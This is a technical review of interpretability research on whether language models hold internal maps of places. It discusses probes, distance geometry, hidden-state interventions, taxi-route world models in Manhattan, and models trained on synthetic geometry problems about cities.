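If the vectors lie on a curved sheet, the straight line between two of them leaves the sheet. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) measure distances along the sheet instead. They link each vector to its nearest neighbours and add up the lengths of the links on the shortest route between two vectors. If the cosine similarity of nearby items depends smoothly on their squared distance, in the same way everywhere, these route lengths are proportional to real distances even when straight-line distances are not.

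They tried this on years, dates and colours rather than places. For the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2, the order along the curve was almost perfect, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were too far apart. When they replaced each year with $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, counting back from the year of GPT-2's release, the correlation between distances was 0.99. For the days of the year in an OpenAI model that turns text into vectors, the correlation between distances was 0.97.

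The logarithmic scale is plausible because people write more about the recent past, but the researchers introduced it after the ordinary scale had failed. We could make almost any curve match if we were free enough to change the target, so the next test should set the scale in advance.

For places, the measured length of a journey could also depend on how many steps it is divided into. This happens if similarity falls off exponentially with distance, as in the illustration of the road, because similarity is then not smooth at short range. With a range of 1,000 km, a 100 km journey has a length among the vectors of 0.44 in one step but 1.41 in ten steps of 10 km. Linking each place only to its nearest neighbours makes the steps short where places are crowded together, so Belgium could look too large compared with Siberia even if the vectors represented both in the same way.

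### Which directions should count

A model's vectors also encode a place's language, fame and size, and all of these affect the distance between whole vectors. How much they disturb the order of the distances depends on how many directions they occupy. Suppose location accounts for 10% of the variance, in two directions, and everything else is random and independent of it. If the other 90% is spread evenly over $k$ directions and the numbers are normally distributed, the correlation between squared distances on the map and among the vectors is

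$$\left(1 + \frac{2 \times 0.9^2}{0.1^2\, k}\right)^{-1/2}$$

With 4,000 other directions, the correlation is 0.98, because the unrelated differences add nearly the same amount to every distance and hardly change the order of the distances. With only two other directions, perhaps fame and language, the correlation is 0.11. The reverse R² is 0.1 in both cases, but 0.1 is the highest possible score in the first case and only a ninth of the maximum in the second.

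Whole vectors can therefore match geography poorly even if two of their directions form a perfect map. Modell and colleagues found that OpenAI's vectors matched simple distances only after being reduced to their first few principal components. They doubt the other components are noise, because these often have a clear structure of their own. Keeping the largest components requires no labels, but it works only if the property being studied is among the main ways the vectors vary. In Llama-2, the largest components mostly separated types of place.

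Researchers can also use labels for something other than location. *Neighbors and relatives* (2025) studied the vectors that a speech model computes for recordings in many languages. It used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups. Geographic distance and vocabulary differences predicted distances in these directions considerably better than they predicted distances in all 512 dimensions, but still explained only 31% of the variance.

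If researchers choose the directions using coordinates, they are fitting a probe again. For example, they might look for a matrix $A$ that makes $\lVert A(w_i - w_j) \rVert$ match the distance between places $i$ and $j$ on the ground. With enough dimensions and few enough places, they will always find one. The match is evidence only if it holds for pairs of places not used to choose $A$, preferably in countries or continents left out entirely. Gupta and colleagues did something close to this when they compared distances between predicted positions, and the match was much weaker for countries than for cities.

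Even a good match on new places can have a simpler cause than a map. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) attributes the similarity between people's judgements of words and models' vectors largely to concreteness, the degree to which a word refers to something we can see or touch. For places, continent could explain a match in the same way. If a model's vectors formed one cluster per continent, distances within clusters would be shorter than distances between them, as they generally are on the ground, and the rank correlation would be positive without any finer arrangement. Comparing only pairs of countries on the same continent would remove this effect.

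The remaining option is to choose which directions to count by changing the vectors along each one and checking whether the model's answers about places change.

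## Evidence from interventions and from models' answers

A linear probe can decode a property that has no effect on what the model writes. Suppose one number in a city's hidden state records how tropical its climate is, and later layers use it only to predict words such as "monsoon". Tropical places are near the equator, so a probe could use this number to estimate the city's distance from the equator, even if the model ignored it when answering questions about location. Gurnee and Tegmark cite *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, for the warning that a model may not use the information a probe can decode.

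To find out what a model does use, researchers intervene, changing a hidden state while the model is running. They can try removing the property altogether. As Chen and colleagues describe it, Elazar and colleagues did this in *Amnesic Probing* (2021) by repeatedly fitting a probe and projecting out what it found. For a linear probe with weights $a$, each round replaces the hidden state $h$ with

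$$h' = h - \frac{a^\top h}{\lVert a \rVert^2}\, a$$

so that this probe now gives the same prediction for every place. If the model's answers are just as good after many rounds, it wasn't relying on anything these probes could read. If they get worse, it was using something in those directions, but that could be climate rather than latitude.

Shifting a city's encoded location is a more direct test for a map. If a model uses coordinates, moving the city's hidden state "north" should change the model's answers about that city to fit a location farther north.

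### Neurons for time and place

A neuron in a transformer computes one weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, then adds a fixed vector, scaled according to that sum, back to the hidden state. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as their probes' weights. Some of these neurons predicted places' locations fairly well by themselves, although nobody had trained them on coordinates.

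One neuron in Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. The researchers gave the model a title and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", so that the next token would give the decade. They then held the neuron at a series of fixed values. This changed the predicted decade for all three works they tried: a famous song, a film and a book.

They did not report a similar test for location. Instead, they silenced two "space neurons", one at a time, by setting their activation to 0 while the model processed Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they listed the ten points in the text where silencing it most increased the model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token.

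For the first neuron, seven of the ten tokens were codes for tropical climates in the Köppen classification, and the other three came in sentences about temperatures or the dry season. The largest rise in loss was 2.1, so the probability of the correct token fell to about an eighth of its original value (if the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual). For the second neuron, five of the ten tokens were "Europe", and the other five also came from passages about Europe, such as one about a Portuguese goalkeeper.

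Gurnee and Tegmark call the existence of such neurons "very strong evidence" that the model uses spatial features. But the features could be "tropical" and "European" rather than coordinates. One of the sentences where silencing the second neuron did the most harm says that Tenerife has the most endemic species in Europe. Tenerife belongs to Spain but is about 300 km off the coast of Africa, so a neuron for "European" explains this case better than a neuron for position.

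The lists contain only the most extreme cases, so the neurons could also encode a coordinate that slightly affects the model's predictions in many other sentences. Holding a space neuron at a series of values, as was done with the time neuron, would help to settle this. If the neuron encodes longitude, the places the model predicts should move gradually from west to east as the value changes.

### Moving Tokyo towards Buenos Aires

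Chen and colleagues used a probe to change GPT-Neo's hidden states for cities. They repeated the step

$$h_{t+1} = h_t - \frac{\partial L(f(h_t), y)}{\partial h_t}$$

where $f$ is the probe, $y$ is the location they want it to predict, and $L$ is the error. Each step moves the probe's prediction closer to $y$. They did this with both ordinary probes and ones trained on distances along the Earth's surface.

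To measure the effect, they trained a classifier to predict each city's country from the model's last hidden states. Shifting the cities' vectors in an earlier layer towards their true locations made the classifier more accurate, shifting them away made it less accurate, and random changes made no difference. When they moved Tokyo towards Buenos Aires, the scores for South American countries rose and those for Asian countries fell, but not enough to change the classifier's prediction.

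However, the researchers supplied the classifier, so its response shows that the later layers pass the change on, but not that the model uses it.

Chen and colleagues therefore also tested the model's own predictions. They gave GPT-Neo unfinished sentences saying that a city "is located in the country of", and changed the city's hidden state in layer 12. Changing it by 80 steps towards the true location raised the model's accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while 80 steps away from it lowered accuracy by about 50 points, to nearly zero.

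They suggest that the model was already close to its best, so better coordinates could hardly help. The fall in accuracy is harder to interpret because steps away from the target can grow without limit. For a linear probe of one coordinate with squared error, each step away multiplies the error by $1 + 2\lVert a \rVert^2$. If this factor is 1.1, 80 steps turn an error of 10° into one of about 20,000°. A hidden state pushed that far may simply disrupt the model. Random changes of the same size would show how much of the fall came from this disruption, but Chen and colleagues report random changes only for the classifier.

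### Shifting the number that a model states

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, asked Llama 2 questions such as "What is the longitude of Korean Empire?" They then used partial least squares regression to find a few directions in the hidden states that varied with the model's numerical answers. Two to six directions were generally enough to reach 95% of the best R² they obtained.

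Next, they shifted the hidden states of new people and places along these directions by varying amounts and computed the rank correlation between the size of the shift and the number in the model's answer. In the 13B model, it was 0.84 for birth years but only 0.55 for longitude. Even a high correlation would show only that the answers changed in the right order. For example, a shift along the main population direction raised the model's answer for the population of Zittau, a German town, from 40,000 to 7.5 billion.

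The shifts also changed answers about other properties. In the 7B model, the average correlation was 0.65 for the targeted property and 0.53 for the others. The gap was larger in the 13B model, but the side effects were still substantial. Some side effects are reasonable, since people born later generally die later. But Heinzerling and Inui suggest that some directions may encode small and large numbers in general. A shift along such a direction could raise a city's stated longitude without changing its position on any internal map.

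In *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026) changed how the model Gemma 2 2B processed a distance rather than a place. They used the names of 249 British towns and cities. One prompt said that a place was "located near the city of", and the others gave a distance instead of "near", from five to a thousand miles. While running the model on a distance prompt, the researchers replaced some of its internal activations with those from the "near" prompt. They then measured how much closer its next-word predictions came to those for "near".

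The replacement had the largest effect in the early layers, at the last word of the stated number, such as "hundred" in "two hundred miles". Longer distances generally gave larger effects, though "a hundred" and "a thousand" miles were exceptions. The researchers describe these results as preliminary. The results help show where the model processes the number, but the study did not try to change any place's location within the model or check whether the cities the model predicted were at the stated distance.

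### A decisive test

A better test would shift one city and ask several kinds of question about it. For example, researchers could shift Madrid's hidden state until a probe places the city 8° further north, in Brittany. If the model works out its answers from a map, they should change together:

| Question about Madrid | Real position | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| How far is it from London? | 1,260 km | 430 km |
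| How far is it from Lisbon? | 500 km | 1,160 km |
| In which direction is Paris? | North-north-east | Almost due east |
| Is Zaragoza or Brest nearer? | Zaragoza | Brest |

A direction that encodes large numbers in general could not produce this pattern, because one distance has to fall while the other rises. If the model had memorized the distances, the shift would not change them. If the model had only regional features, its answers should switch at some point from fitting Spain to fitting France, rather than change gradually with the size of the shift.

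The researchers should also check that the model still gives the same distance from Paris to London and still names Madrid as the capital of Spain. Shifting the vector by the same length in a random direction should not have the same effect.

Researchers who shift a model's vectors to test whether it uses a coordinate would have to choose the direction carefully, because a probe's weights may not point in the direction in which the vectors change with that coordinate. Suppose each city's vector is (latitude + fame, fame). A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers the latitude perfectly. The smallest shift that raises the probe's prediction by one degree is (0.5, −0.5), but it also lowers the city's fame. The shift that changes only latitude is (1, 0). If shifting vectors along a probe's weights doesn't change the model's answers as expected, that is therefore weak evidence that the model has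 no map.

No published study appears to have run this whole test on a language model trained on ordinary text. Heinzerling and Inui checked stated coordinates, and Chen and colleagues checked countries, but neither group checked whether distances, directions and neighbours changed together.

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides data that could help, listing 3,552 cities with their country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone and continent. The benchmark tests methods for finding the part of a hidden state that holds one of these attributes. For example, researchers replace this part of Paris's hidden state with Tokyo's and then check the model's answers about Paris. The score averages how often the chosen attribute changes to Tokyo's and how often the other attributes stay the same.

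If a model used an internal map to work out time zones from longitude, giving Paris the longitude of Tokyo should also change its time zone, but that change would lower this score. A perfect score would suggest that the model stores longitude and time zone as separate facts. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark, uses these cities but tests only country, continent and language.

### Working out a city from its distances

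*Connecting the Dots* (2024) comes close to the decisive test by training a model on new distances and checking what else it could then answer. The researchers gave five well-known cities, including Paris and Lagos, meaningless names such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples per city, each giving the distance or direction to a known city at least 2,000 km away. They added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them with ones it had memorized.

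After training on distances, the model answered questions about each unnamed city's identity, country and food more accurately than a baseline in which the researchers swapped the city names. No single training example contained this information, so the model must have combined many distances with what it already knew about cities. A collection of unrelated facts would not easily allow this.

The distances the model gave were less consistent with a map. Its average error was 283 km for known cities more than 2,000 km away, but it did worse on closer ones. A model that had placed City 50337 at Paris on a map should have been able to give a short distance to Brussels. The paper suggests that the model had trouble producing distances outside the range it was trained on. If so, it may have had the right location but been unable to give the short distances that follow from it.

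### Maps drawn from answers

We can also look for a map without access to hidden states, by asking a model about each point on a grid. The question gives a latitude and longitude and asks whether the point is on land or water. If the model gives these two words the log-probabilities $\ell_L$ and $\ell_W$, the shade of the point on the map is

$$p(\text{land}) = \frac{e^{\ell_L}}{e^{\ell_L} + e^{\ell_W}}$$

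A grid with a point every two degrees takes 16,200 questions. Each question has its own conversation, so the model can't use its earlier answers to make later ones consistent.

Small models tend to produce a few large, smooth patches of land, while many larger ones produce recognisable continents. The smoothness suggests that the models are not just reproducing memorised coordinates of individual towns, which would give scattered dots. But a model could fill the gaps by treating each point like the nearest memorised coordinates. The test also involves no place names, so even a perfect map of coastlines would not show that the model links the name "Rome" to the city's location.

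A poor map doesn't show that the model lacks geographic knowledge. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, reports that Manvi and colleagues (2023) got poor predictions of population density and wealth when they gave models only coordinates. The predictions improved greatly when they added the address and nearby places and fine-tuned the models on such prompts. Most people would also struggle to say what is at 15° north and 12° east, even if they could point to Niger on a map.

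### Distances, directions and routes

Perez also summarises *MapEval* (2025), a test with 700 multiple-choice questions about maps, covering 180 cities. None of 30 models scored above 67%, and all were more than 20 points behind people. The models did worst on distances, directions and planning routes. Some questions came with map images or access to online map services, so the scores don't measure remembered geography alone. The scores also predate the current generation of models and may be a poor guide to how it performs.

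Some direction questions can help distinguish a map from regional associations, because regional knowledge gives the wrong answer where even a fairly rough map gives the right one. *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models* (2024) asks for the direction from Portland, Oregon, to Toronto. The answer is south-east, even though Canada is north of the United States. The paper also asks about New York and Quito. Quito is south-west of New York, even though South America is mostly east of North America.

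### Good probes with poor answers

El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, found a clear gap between what a probe could decode and what a model could answer. They asked Llama-3-8B for the latitudes of places, and with the best prompt, 72% of its answers were correct to the whole degree. They then wrote 5,000 yes-or-no questions asking whether one place had a higher latitude than another, using places whose latitudes the model had given correctly.

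A linear formula using only five directions in the hidden states predicted latitude with an R² above 0.8. But the model's accuracy on the comparisons was between 38% and 56% over ten different prompts, when guessing would give about 50%. It reached about 75% on similar questions about who was born or died first. (The paper's sample questions give "Yes" as the answer to whether Cairo's latitude is higher than Jerusalem's, although Cairo is almost two degrees further south. If the full set contains similar mistakes, the model's true accuracy may be higher.)

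The researchers then shifted the hidden state of the second place along the main latitude direction and counted how many answers flipped. This flipped few more answers than a random shift did. The researchers suggest that this is because the model was already nearly guessing. Their measure also counts flips from "yes" to "no" and from "no" to "yes" alike, so even a large effect would not have shown that the answers changed in the direction expected from the shift.

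The paper's results for latitude don't support its conclusion that models use these directions to compare numbers. Llama-3-8B could state two latitudes correctly and still fail to compare them, so it didn't fail for lack of information. Larger or newer models may do better.

Whether a model that does better is using the direction a probe has found could be tested by comparing the model's errors with the probe's. If it is, the model should tend to give wrong answers about the same pairs of cities that the probe puts in the wrong order.

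### Good answers without a map

A model could also answer many geography questions correctly without a single internal map, by recalling separate memorized facts. For example, many texts give the distance from London to Paris. To find out whether a model's answers come from a single map, researchers can check whether the answers are consistent with one another.

The simplest check of a model's distance estimates is the triangle inequality: a route through a third city can't be shorter than the direct one. If a model's answers put Paris 900 km from Berlin, Berlin 500 km from Warsaw, and Paris 1,600 km from Warsaw, no map can fit all three. But this test is easy to pass, since a model that answered "10,000 km" for every pair of cities would never violate the inequality.

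Fitting the answers to a globe is much stricter. Let $D_{ij}$ be the stated distance between cities $i$ and $j$, and $R$ the Earth's radius. We can compute the table

$$G_{ij} = \cos(D_{ij}/R)$$

If the distances are between points on a globe that are not all on one great circle, this table has exactly three non-zero eigenvalues, all positive, and their eigenvectors give the cities' positions. Only three places on a globe can all be 10,000 km from one another. If that distance were stated for every pair among fifty cities, all fifty eigenvalues would be close to 1.

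Real answers will contain errors, so researchers would find the layout of cities on a globe that best fits the stated distances, then measure how much those distances differ from the ones in the layout. Fifty cities have 1,225 distances between them, but a layout has only 97 free parameters. Suppose the answers have a typical error of 100 km. If the model recalled each distance separately and the errors were independent, even the best layout would typically miss the answers by about 96 km. If the answers all came from a single distorted map, a layout different from the real one would fit them perfectly.

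The consistency check is therefore separate from the accuracy check. A model that had swapped Italy and Japan on an otherwise accurate map could pass the consistency check but fail the accuracy check.

The questions should include pairs of cities that people rarely write about together, such as Turin and Omaha, and researchers should ask each question in a separate conversation. They should prevent the model from writing out calculations or using tools. Otherwise, it could recall the coordinates of both cities and put them into the standard distance formula. Its answers would fit a globe almost perfectly, even if the distances between its vectors for the cities had nothing to do with geography.

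## Evidence from models trained on worlds with a known map

When a probe recovers Rome's position from Llama-2, researchers can't tell which of the two trillion training tokens the model learned it from. They can avoid this problem by training a model on text generated from a small world they have chosen. Because they know every place and connection in that world, they can check a decoded map against the true one. They can also test whether the model's behaviour fits the decoded map, and change the text to see how the map changes. If they use arbitrary codes as place names, spelling and fame give no clues to location.

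In the influential early paper *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello without giving it the board. A probe could recover the contents of each square from the hidden states. When the researchers edited the hidden states to match a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to fit that board. Their successful probes were nonlinear, but Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe was enough if it labelled pieces as "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. A linear probe's success depends on the coordinates it has to predict, as it does with longitude on a globe.

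### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets as their world. Each line of training text gives codes for a taxi's origin and destination, then the taxi's moves (such as N or SW) and an end marker. The text contains no coordinates or street names.

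The researchers trained separate models on three kinds of route between real pick-up and drop-off points: the shortest routes, the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and random walks.

All three models appeared to have learned the city's layout. Nearly all of their next moves were legal, and given a new origin and destination, they produced valid routes at least 96% of the time. Of the routes from the shortest-route model, 97% were the shortest possible.

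Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect-4 to show why legal next moves are weak evidence that a model tracks the board. Players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board. Two different positions can also allow the same moves for many turns before their legal moves differ.

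They therefore compared whole continuations. In the compression test, two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, so the model should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the two routes end in different situations. Let $B$ be the set of shortest continuations that are legal after the first route but not the second, and let $M$ be the set that the model allows after the first but not the second. The recall is

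$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap M|}{|B|}$$

A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives every step a probability above 1%.

Finally, they forced the taxi to take detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's move with a random legal one and let the model continue from there.

| Training routes | Intersection found by linear probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
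|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 74% |

The 1% column shows the sharp fall that Quanta Magazine described, although the researchers changed 1% of the moves rather than blocking 1% of the streets. The shortest routes in the training text average about 38 moves. If each move has a 1% chance of being changed, about $0.99^{38} = 68\%$ of such routes would have no detour, which is close to the 69% of the model's routes that were valid. A single detour therefore seems to have been enough to make the model's route invalid in most cases. Yet on ordinary routes, a linear probe correctly identified the intersection the taxi had reached 91% of the time.

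The researchers also reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes. They kept the real intersections in place and added a false street only when a route could not be explained without one. The map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have to pass above neighbouring streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, the researchers introduced random errors into correct routes at the model's own error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

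The Othello models showed a similar contrast. The model trained on championship games usually treated two openings differently even when they led to the same board, and it broke down as soon as unexpected moves were forced on it. The model trained on synthetic games passed both tests.

Some of the taxi models' problems came from too little training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained smaller models on the same random walks for six passes through the text instead of one. With ordinary next-word training, 85% of routes were valid with 75% random detours. When they also trained the model to predict its own next hidden state from the current one and the next move, the share of valid routes rose to 95%, and the reconstructed map had only scattered, mostly local errors.

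### A correct map with wrong turns

A map reconstructed from a model's routes can be wrong because the model learned the wrong streets, or because it learned the right ones but failed to track its position. *World Modeling in Transformers* examined the hidden states of Vafa and colleagues' random-walk model to find out which was the case.

For each intersection $v$, the researchers averaged the hidden states from many rides at the moment the taxi was there, then subtracted the average over all intersections:

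$$u_v = c_v - \bar{c}$$

They call $u_v$ the intersection's feature. On new rides, they guessed the current intersection by picking the one whose average was closest to the current hidden state. The guess was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections.

They then tested whether the model uses these features by moving the taxi in its hidden states. Suppose the taxi is at $X$, one move from its destination, and another intersection $T$ is also one move away but in a different direction. The researchers changed the hidden state to

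$$h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X$$

After the edit, the model chose the move that leads from $T$ to the destination in 93% of 200 trials. It never chose that move without the edit, and did so in 8% of trials when the edit used the features of random intersections.

The hidden states also encoded the streets. When the researchers converted each intersection's average hidden state directly into predictions for the next move, they recovered the exact set of legal moves at 99.4% of intersections. Always guessing the most common set would be right at less than 10%. To test whether the hidden states also encoded where each street leads, they fitted one linear probe per move to predict the feature of the next intersection. At intersections left out of the fitting, the probes identified the correct next intersection 89.2% of the time.

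The routes looked so bad because the model's features for different intersections overlap. It has to fit features for over 4,500 intersections into hidden states of 1,600 numbers. If the signal for the taxi's true position is weak, the feature for another intersection can become stronger, and the model may output a move that is legal only there. This happens mostly on long rides, far from the destination. In the routes used to draw the map, the origin and destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training text.

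The compression test has a similar problem. In the 146 pairs of routes the researchers inspected, both hidden states pointed to the correct shared intersection every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept the routes fixed and moved only the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

As a check, they strengthened the feature of the true intersection after every move:

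| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rides with no illegal move, on the routes used for the map | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Rides that reach the destination despite 75% detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

These detours always use the model's least likely legal move, so they are harder than random ones. The edit removed about two thirds of the failures in the first test, but only a quarter in the second test and a third in the third test. Losing track of position therefore explains most of the strange streets on the reconstructed map. It may explain a larger share of the failures in the other two tests than the edit removed, because editing one layer may not fix everything, but the study hasn't shown that it explains them all.

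### Right streets without matching distances

A street map is correct as a graph if it has the right intersections and the right streets between them. This does not require any particular distances between the vectors. Give every intersection $v$ a vector $e_v$ of length 1, with all the vectors at right angles to one another. For each move $m$, let $m(v)$ be the intersection it leads to from $v$, and define the matrix

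$$T_m = \sum_v e_{m(v)}\, e_v^\top$$

Multiplying $e_v$ by $T_m$ gives exactly $e_{m(v)}$, so the model can follow every street without error. But any two of these vectors are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, whether their intersections are one block apart or at opposite ends of the island.

The taxi model is not a pure lookup table like this one, because a linear probe located new intersections almost perfectly. If the vectors had been at right angles, the probe could only have guessed the average location. Some of that success may come from how the researchers built the features. Rides are short, so rides through neighbouring intersections tend to share origins and destinations, and averaging over them makes the neighbours' features similar. This is probably why the same probe partly worked even on an untrained copy of the model.

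The distances between the features reflect the legal moves at each intersection more than its location. For 91% of intersections, the feature was more similar to the average for intersections with the same legal moves than to the average for any group with different legal moves. The researchers also sorted the features into 104 clusters. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the clusters scored 0.57 against groups with the same legal moves and 0.19 against groups of nearby intersections. Among pairs with the same legal moves, closer intersections had more similar features, with an average cosine similarity of 0.29 for the nearest fifth on the map and 0.21 for the farthest fifth.

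This arrangement makes sense for a model that has to predict the next move, because two intersections with the same legal moves call for similar predictions even if they are miles apart. It also limits the errors that result when the model confuses two such intersections, since a move that is legal at one is legal at the other.

The study gives enough information to limit how flat a map the features could form, although it doesn't report reverse prediction. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the features along principal component $i$, then at layer 18 the ratio $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$ is 101. The share of the variance in the two largest components can therefore be at most

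$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}{\sum_i \lambda_i} \le \sqrt{\frac{2 \sum_i \lambda_i^2}{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{101}} \approx 0.14$$

Latitude and longitude together can explain at most this 14%. The model nearly meets the weakest condition, linear decodability, and has nearly the right streets, but its features are far from an affine image or a scaled copy of Manhattan.

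The researchers found that the model uses direction, but they did not test whether it uses the coordinates that the probe finds. A plane in the hidden states encodes the bearing from the taxi to its destination, with a typical error of 18°. When the researchers removed this plane, 99.5% of moves remained legal, but the share of long rides that reached their destination fell from 94% to 23%. When they set the bearing themselves, the taxi followed it. A bearing depends on where both intersections are, so this is indirect evidence that the model uses more than a list of streets.

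### Why other routes teach a worse map

*World Modeling in Transformers* ran the same measurements on the models trained on shortest routes:

| Training routes | Intersections decoded reliably | Next intersection predicted correctly | Exact legal moves recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 23.5% | 18.1% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 17.1% | 12.2% | 22.3% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 99.4% |

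Both shortest-route models had learned the bearing to the destination almost as well as the random-walk model, but they hadn't learned the street map. A taxi taking the shortest route from Harlem to Wall Street has no reason to turn back north, so the shortest-route training text contains few examples of such turns and what follows them, while the random-walk text includes all of them.

The amount of training can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained on routes with traffic processed more tokens, counting repeats, than the random-walk model (about 8.4 billion versus 4.7 billion). But the random-walk text was longer and more varied, so the study doesn't separate the effect of the kind of route from that of the number of different routes.

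The shortest-route model also gives a reason for caution about linear probes, because a probe's directions were better than the averaged features for reading the taxi's position but worse for changing it. In a separate check, the probe identified the taxi's current intersection 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the averaged features. But when the researchers used the probe's directions to move the taxi in the hidden states, the model responded in only 21% of trials, compared with 36% for the averaged features.

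### Cities known only through geometry problems

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) studies how a model represents places when its training text is about distances and angles instead of street directions. Park gave each of 5,075 real cities a code and used the cities' coordinates to generate text from seven kinds of geometry problem. For example, "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769" gives the distance between two cities. Other problems ask for an angle, the area of a triangle, or whether two lines cross. The coordinates themselves never appear in the text.

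Park first trained a separate model on each kind of problem. The city vectors formed very different shapes across the models, even though the world was the same. Training on angles produced a curved sheet, distances produced threads, and compass directions produced separate fragments. A linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates from most of these models, so its success was of little use in telling the shapes apart.

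Training on distances produced the geometry least like the others. This is surprising, because the distances between all the cities determine the whole map. Evidently, a model can compute the distances between cities even if the distances between their vectors aren't proportional to them.

Park then trained models on two or three kinds of problem and compared them by centred kernel alignment, a score that is 1 if one model's vectors are a rotated and rescaled copy of the other's. The models became much more alike, even when they had no kind of problem in common, and their average score reached about 0.85 in the later layers. With all seven kinds, the vectors came closer to a flat map, and the map of the world appeared in their largest principal components without a probe.

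No model could learn the crossing problem when trained on it alone, but models could learn it when Park combined it with any other problem. They may have learned the map they needed from the other problem.

Park next tested whether fine-tuning could add cities to the seven-problem model's map. He placed 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and fine-tuned the model on one kind of problem involving them, mixed with old problems and a few examples of the other kinds. After training on angles, the model could use the new cities to a significant extent in all the other problems, but training on distances let it use them only for distances.

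Models fine-tuned on two kinds of problem consistently fell short of Park's benchmark when one of the kinds was distances. The benchmark was to do as well on each problem as the better of the two models fine-tuned on just one of those kinds, since adding a second kind should help or at least do no harm.

Park fitted a linear probe to 4,000 of the original cities and applied it to the new cities in Atlantis. After the model was fine-tuned on angles and compass directions, the probe placed Atlantis roughly in the right location. When the fine-tuning included distances, the errors were nearly ten times as large. In a model trained on Atlantis from the start, the probe placed the Atlantis cities as accurately as any others, so their location did not cause the errors.

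This last result is a successful block hold-out, since the probe had no labels from Atlantis. The test is easier than leaving out the Americas, because there are labelled cities on both sides of Atlantis.

In *Connecting the Dots*, training on distances did help GPT-3.5 answer other questions. But that model only had to link a new name to a city it already knew, whereas adding Atlantis meant learning a new location.

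### The luck of the random seed

Training starts from random weights and goes through the text in a random order. A number called the seed fixes both, so two models that differ only in their seed can end up with different vectors. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 models on the seven kinds of geometry problem, changing only the seed. The models' final losses were within 5% of one another.

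They then taught every model to give the signed angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. The four cities in each training problem were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test problems mixed the two groups. Accuracy on these ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 of the 278 models reached 30%. Most models had learned the training version well, with a median accuracy of 89% on new problems that didn't mix the groups.

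Lower loss before fine-tuning was associated with better results, but explained only 17% of the variance. To test whether the learned map was responsible, Yang and Park added a vector computed from each city's true coordinates to the hidden states throughout training. Accuracy on mixed problems rose from 17% to 90%. With the coordinates shuffled among the cities, it stayed at 17%. The model therefore benefited from the geometry itself, not just from having a consistent label for each city.

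They also trained two poor models to match the hidden states of one of the best models, which copied its geometry into them. Their accuracy rose to 28% and 27%. Training them to match the best model's answers instead left them at 7%. Two models can therefore give nearly the same answers even when only one has vectors that support solving the new problem.

Yang and Park could not identify what makes a geometry good. Simple geometric summaries of the vectors were barely related to later accuracy. The 10% of models that scored best on a linear probe before fine-tuning included 7 of the 15 good models, far more than expected by chance, but missed the other 8.

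In one variation, the researchers trained models on text that never mentioned a city in the Americas together with one elsewhere. These models learned two separate maps, and the text gave little information about where one lay relative to the other. Later training on problems that connected the two groups of cities blurred the maps together without joining them properly, and accuracy on the new mixed problems stayed at about 11%. A model may therefore fail to combine two good regional maps if the text that relates them comes too late in training.

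### A layout from pairwise descriptions

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model already trained on ordinary text. They invented a city 100 km across with 1,024 named places and trained the model further on sentences giving the distance and compass bearing from one place to another.

When the training text included 80% of the pairs of places, the model gave the distances for the remaining pairs with an average error of 0.11%. With 40% of the pairs, the average error was 2.6%. A probe fitted to 90% of the places then located the others with an average error of 1.2 km, compared with 39 km on the model before this training. The probe was a small neural network, so the result does not show that a linear probe could locate the places.

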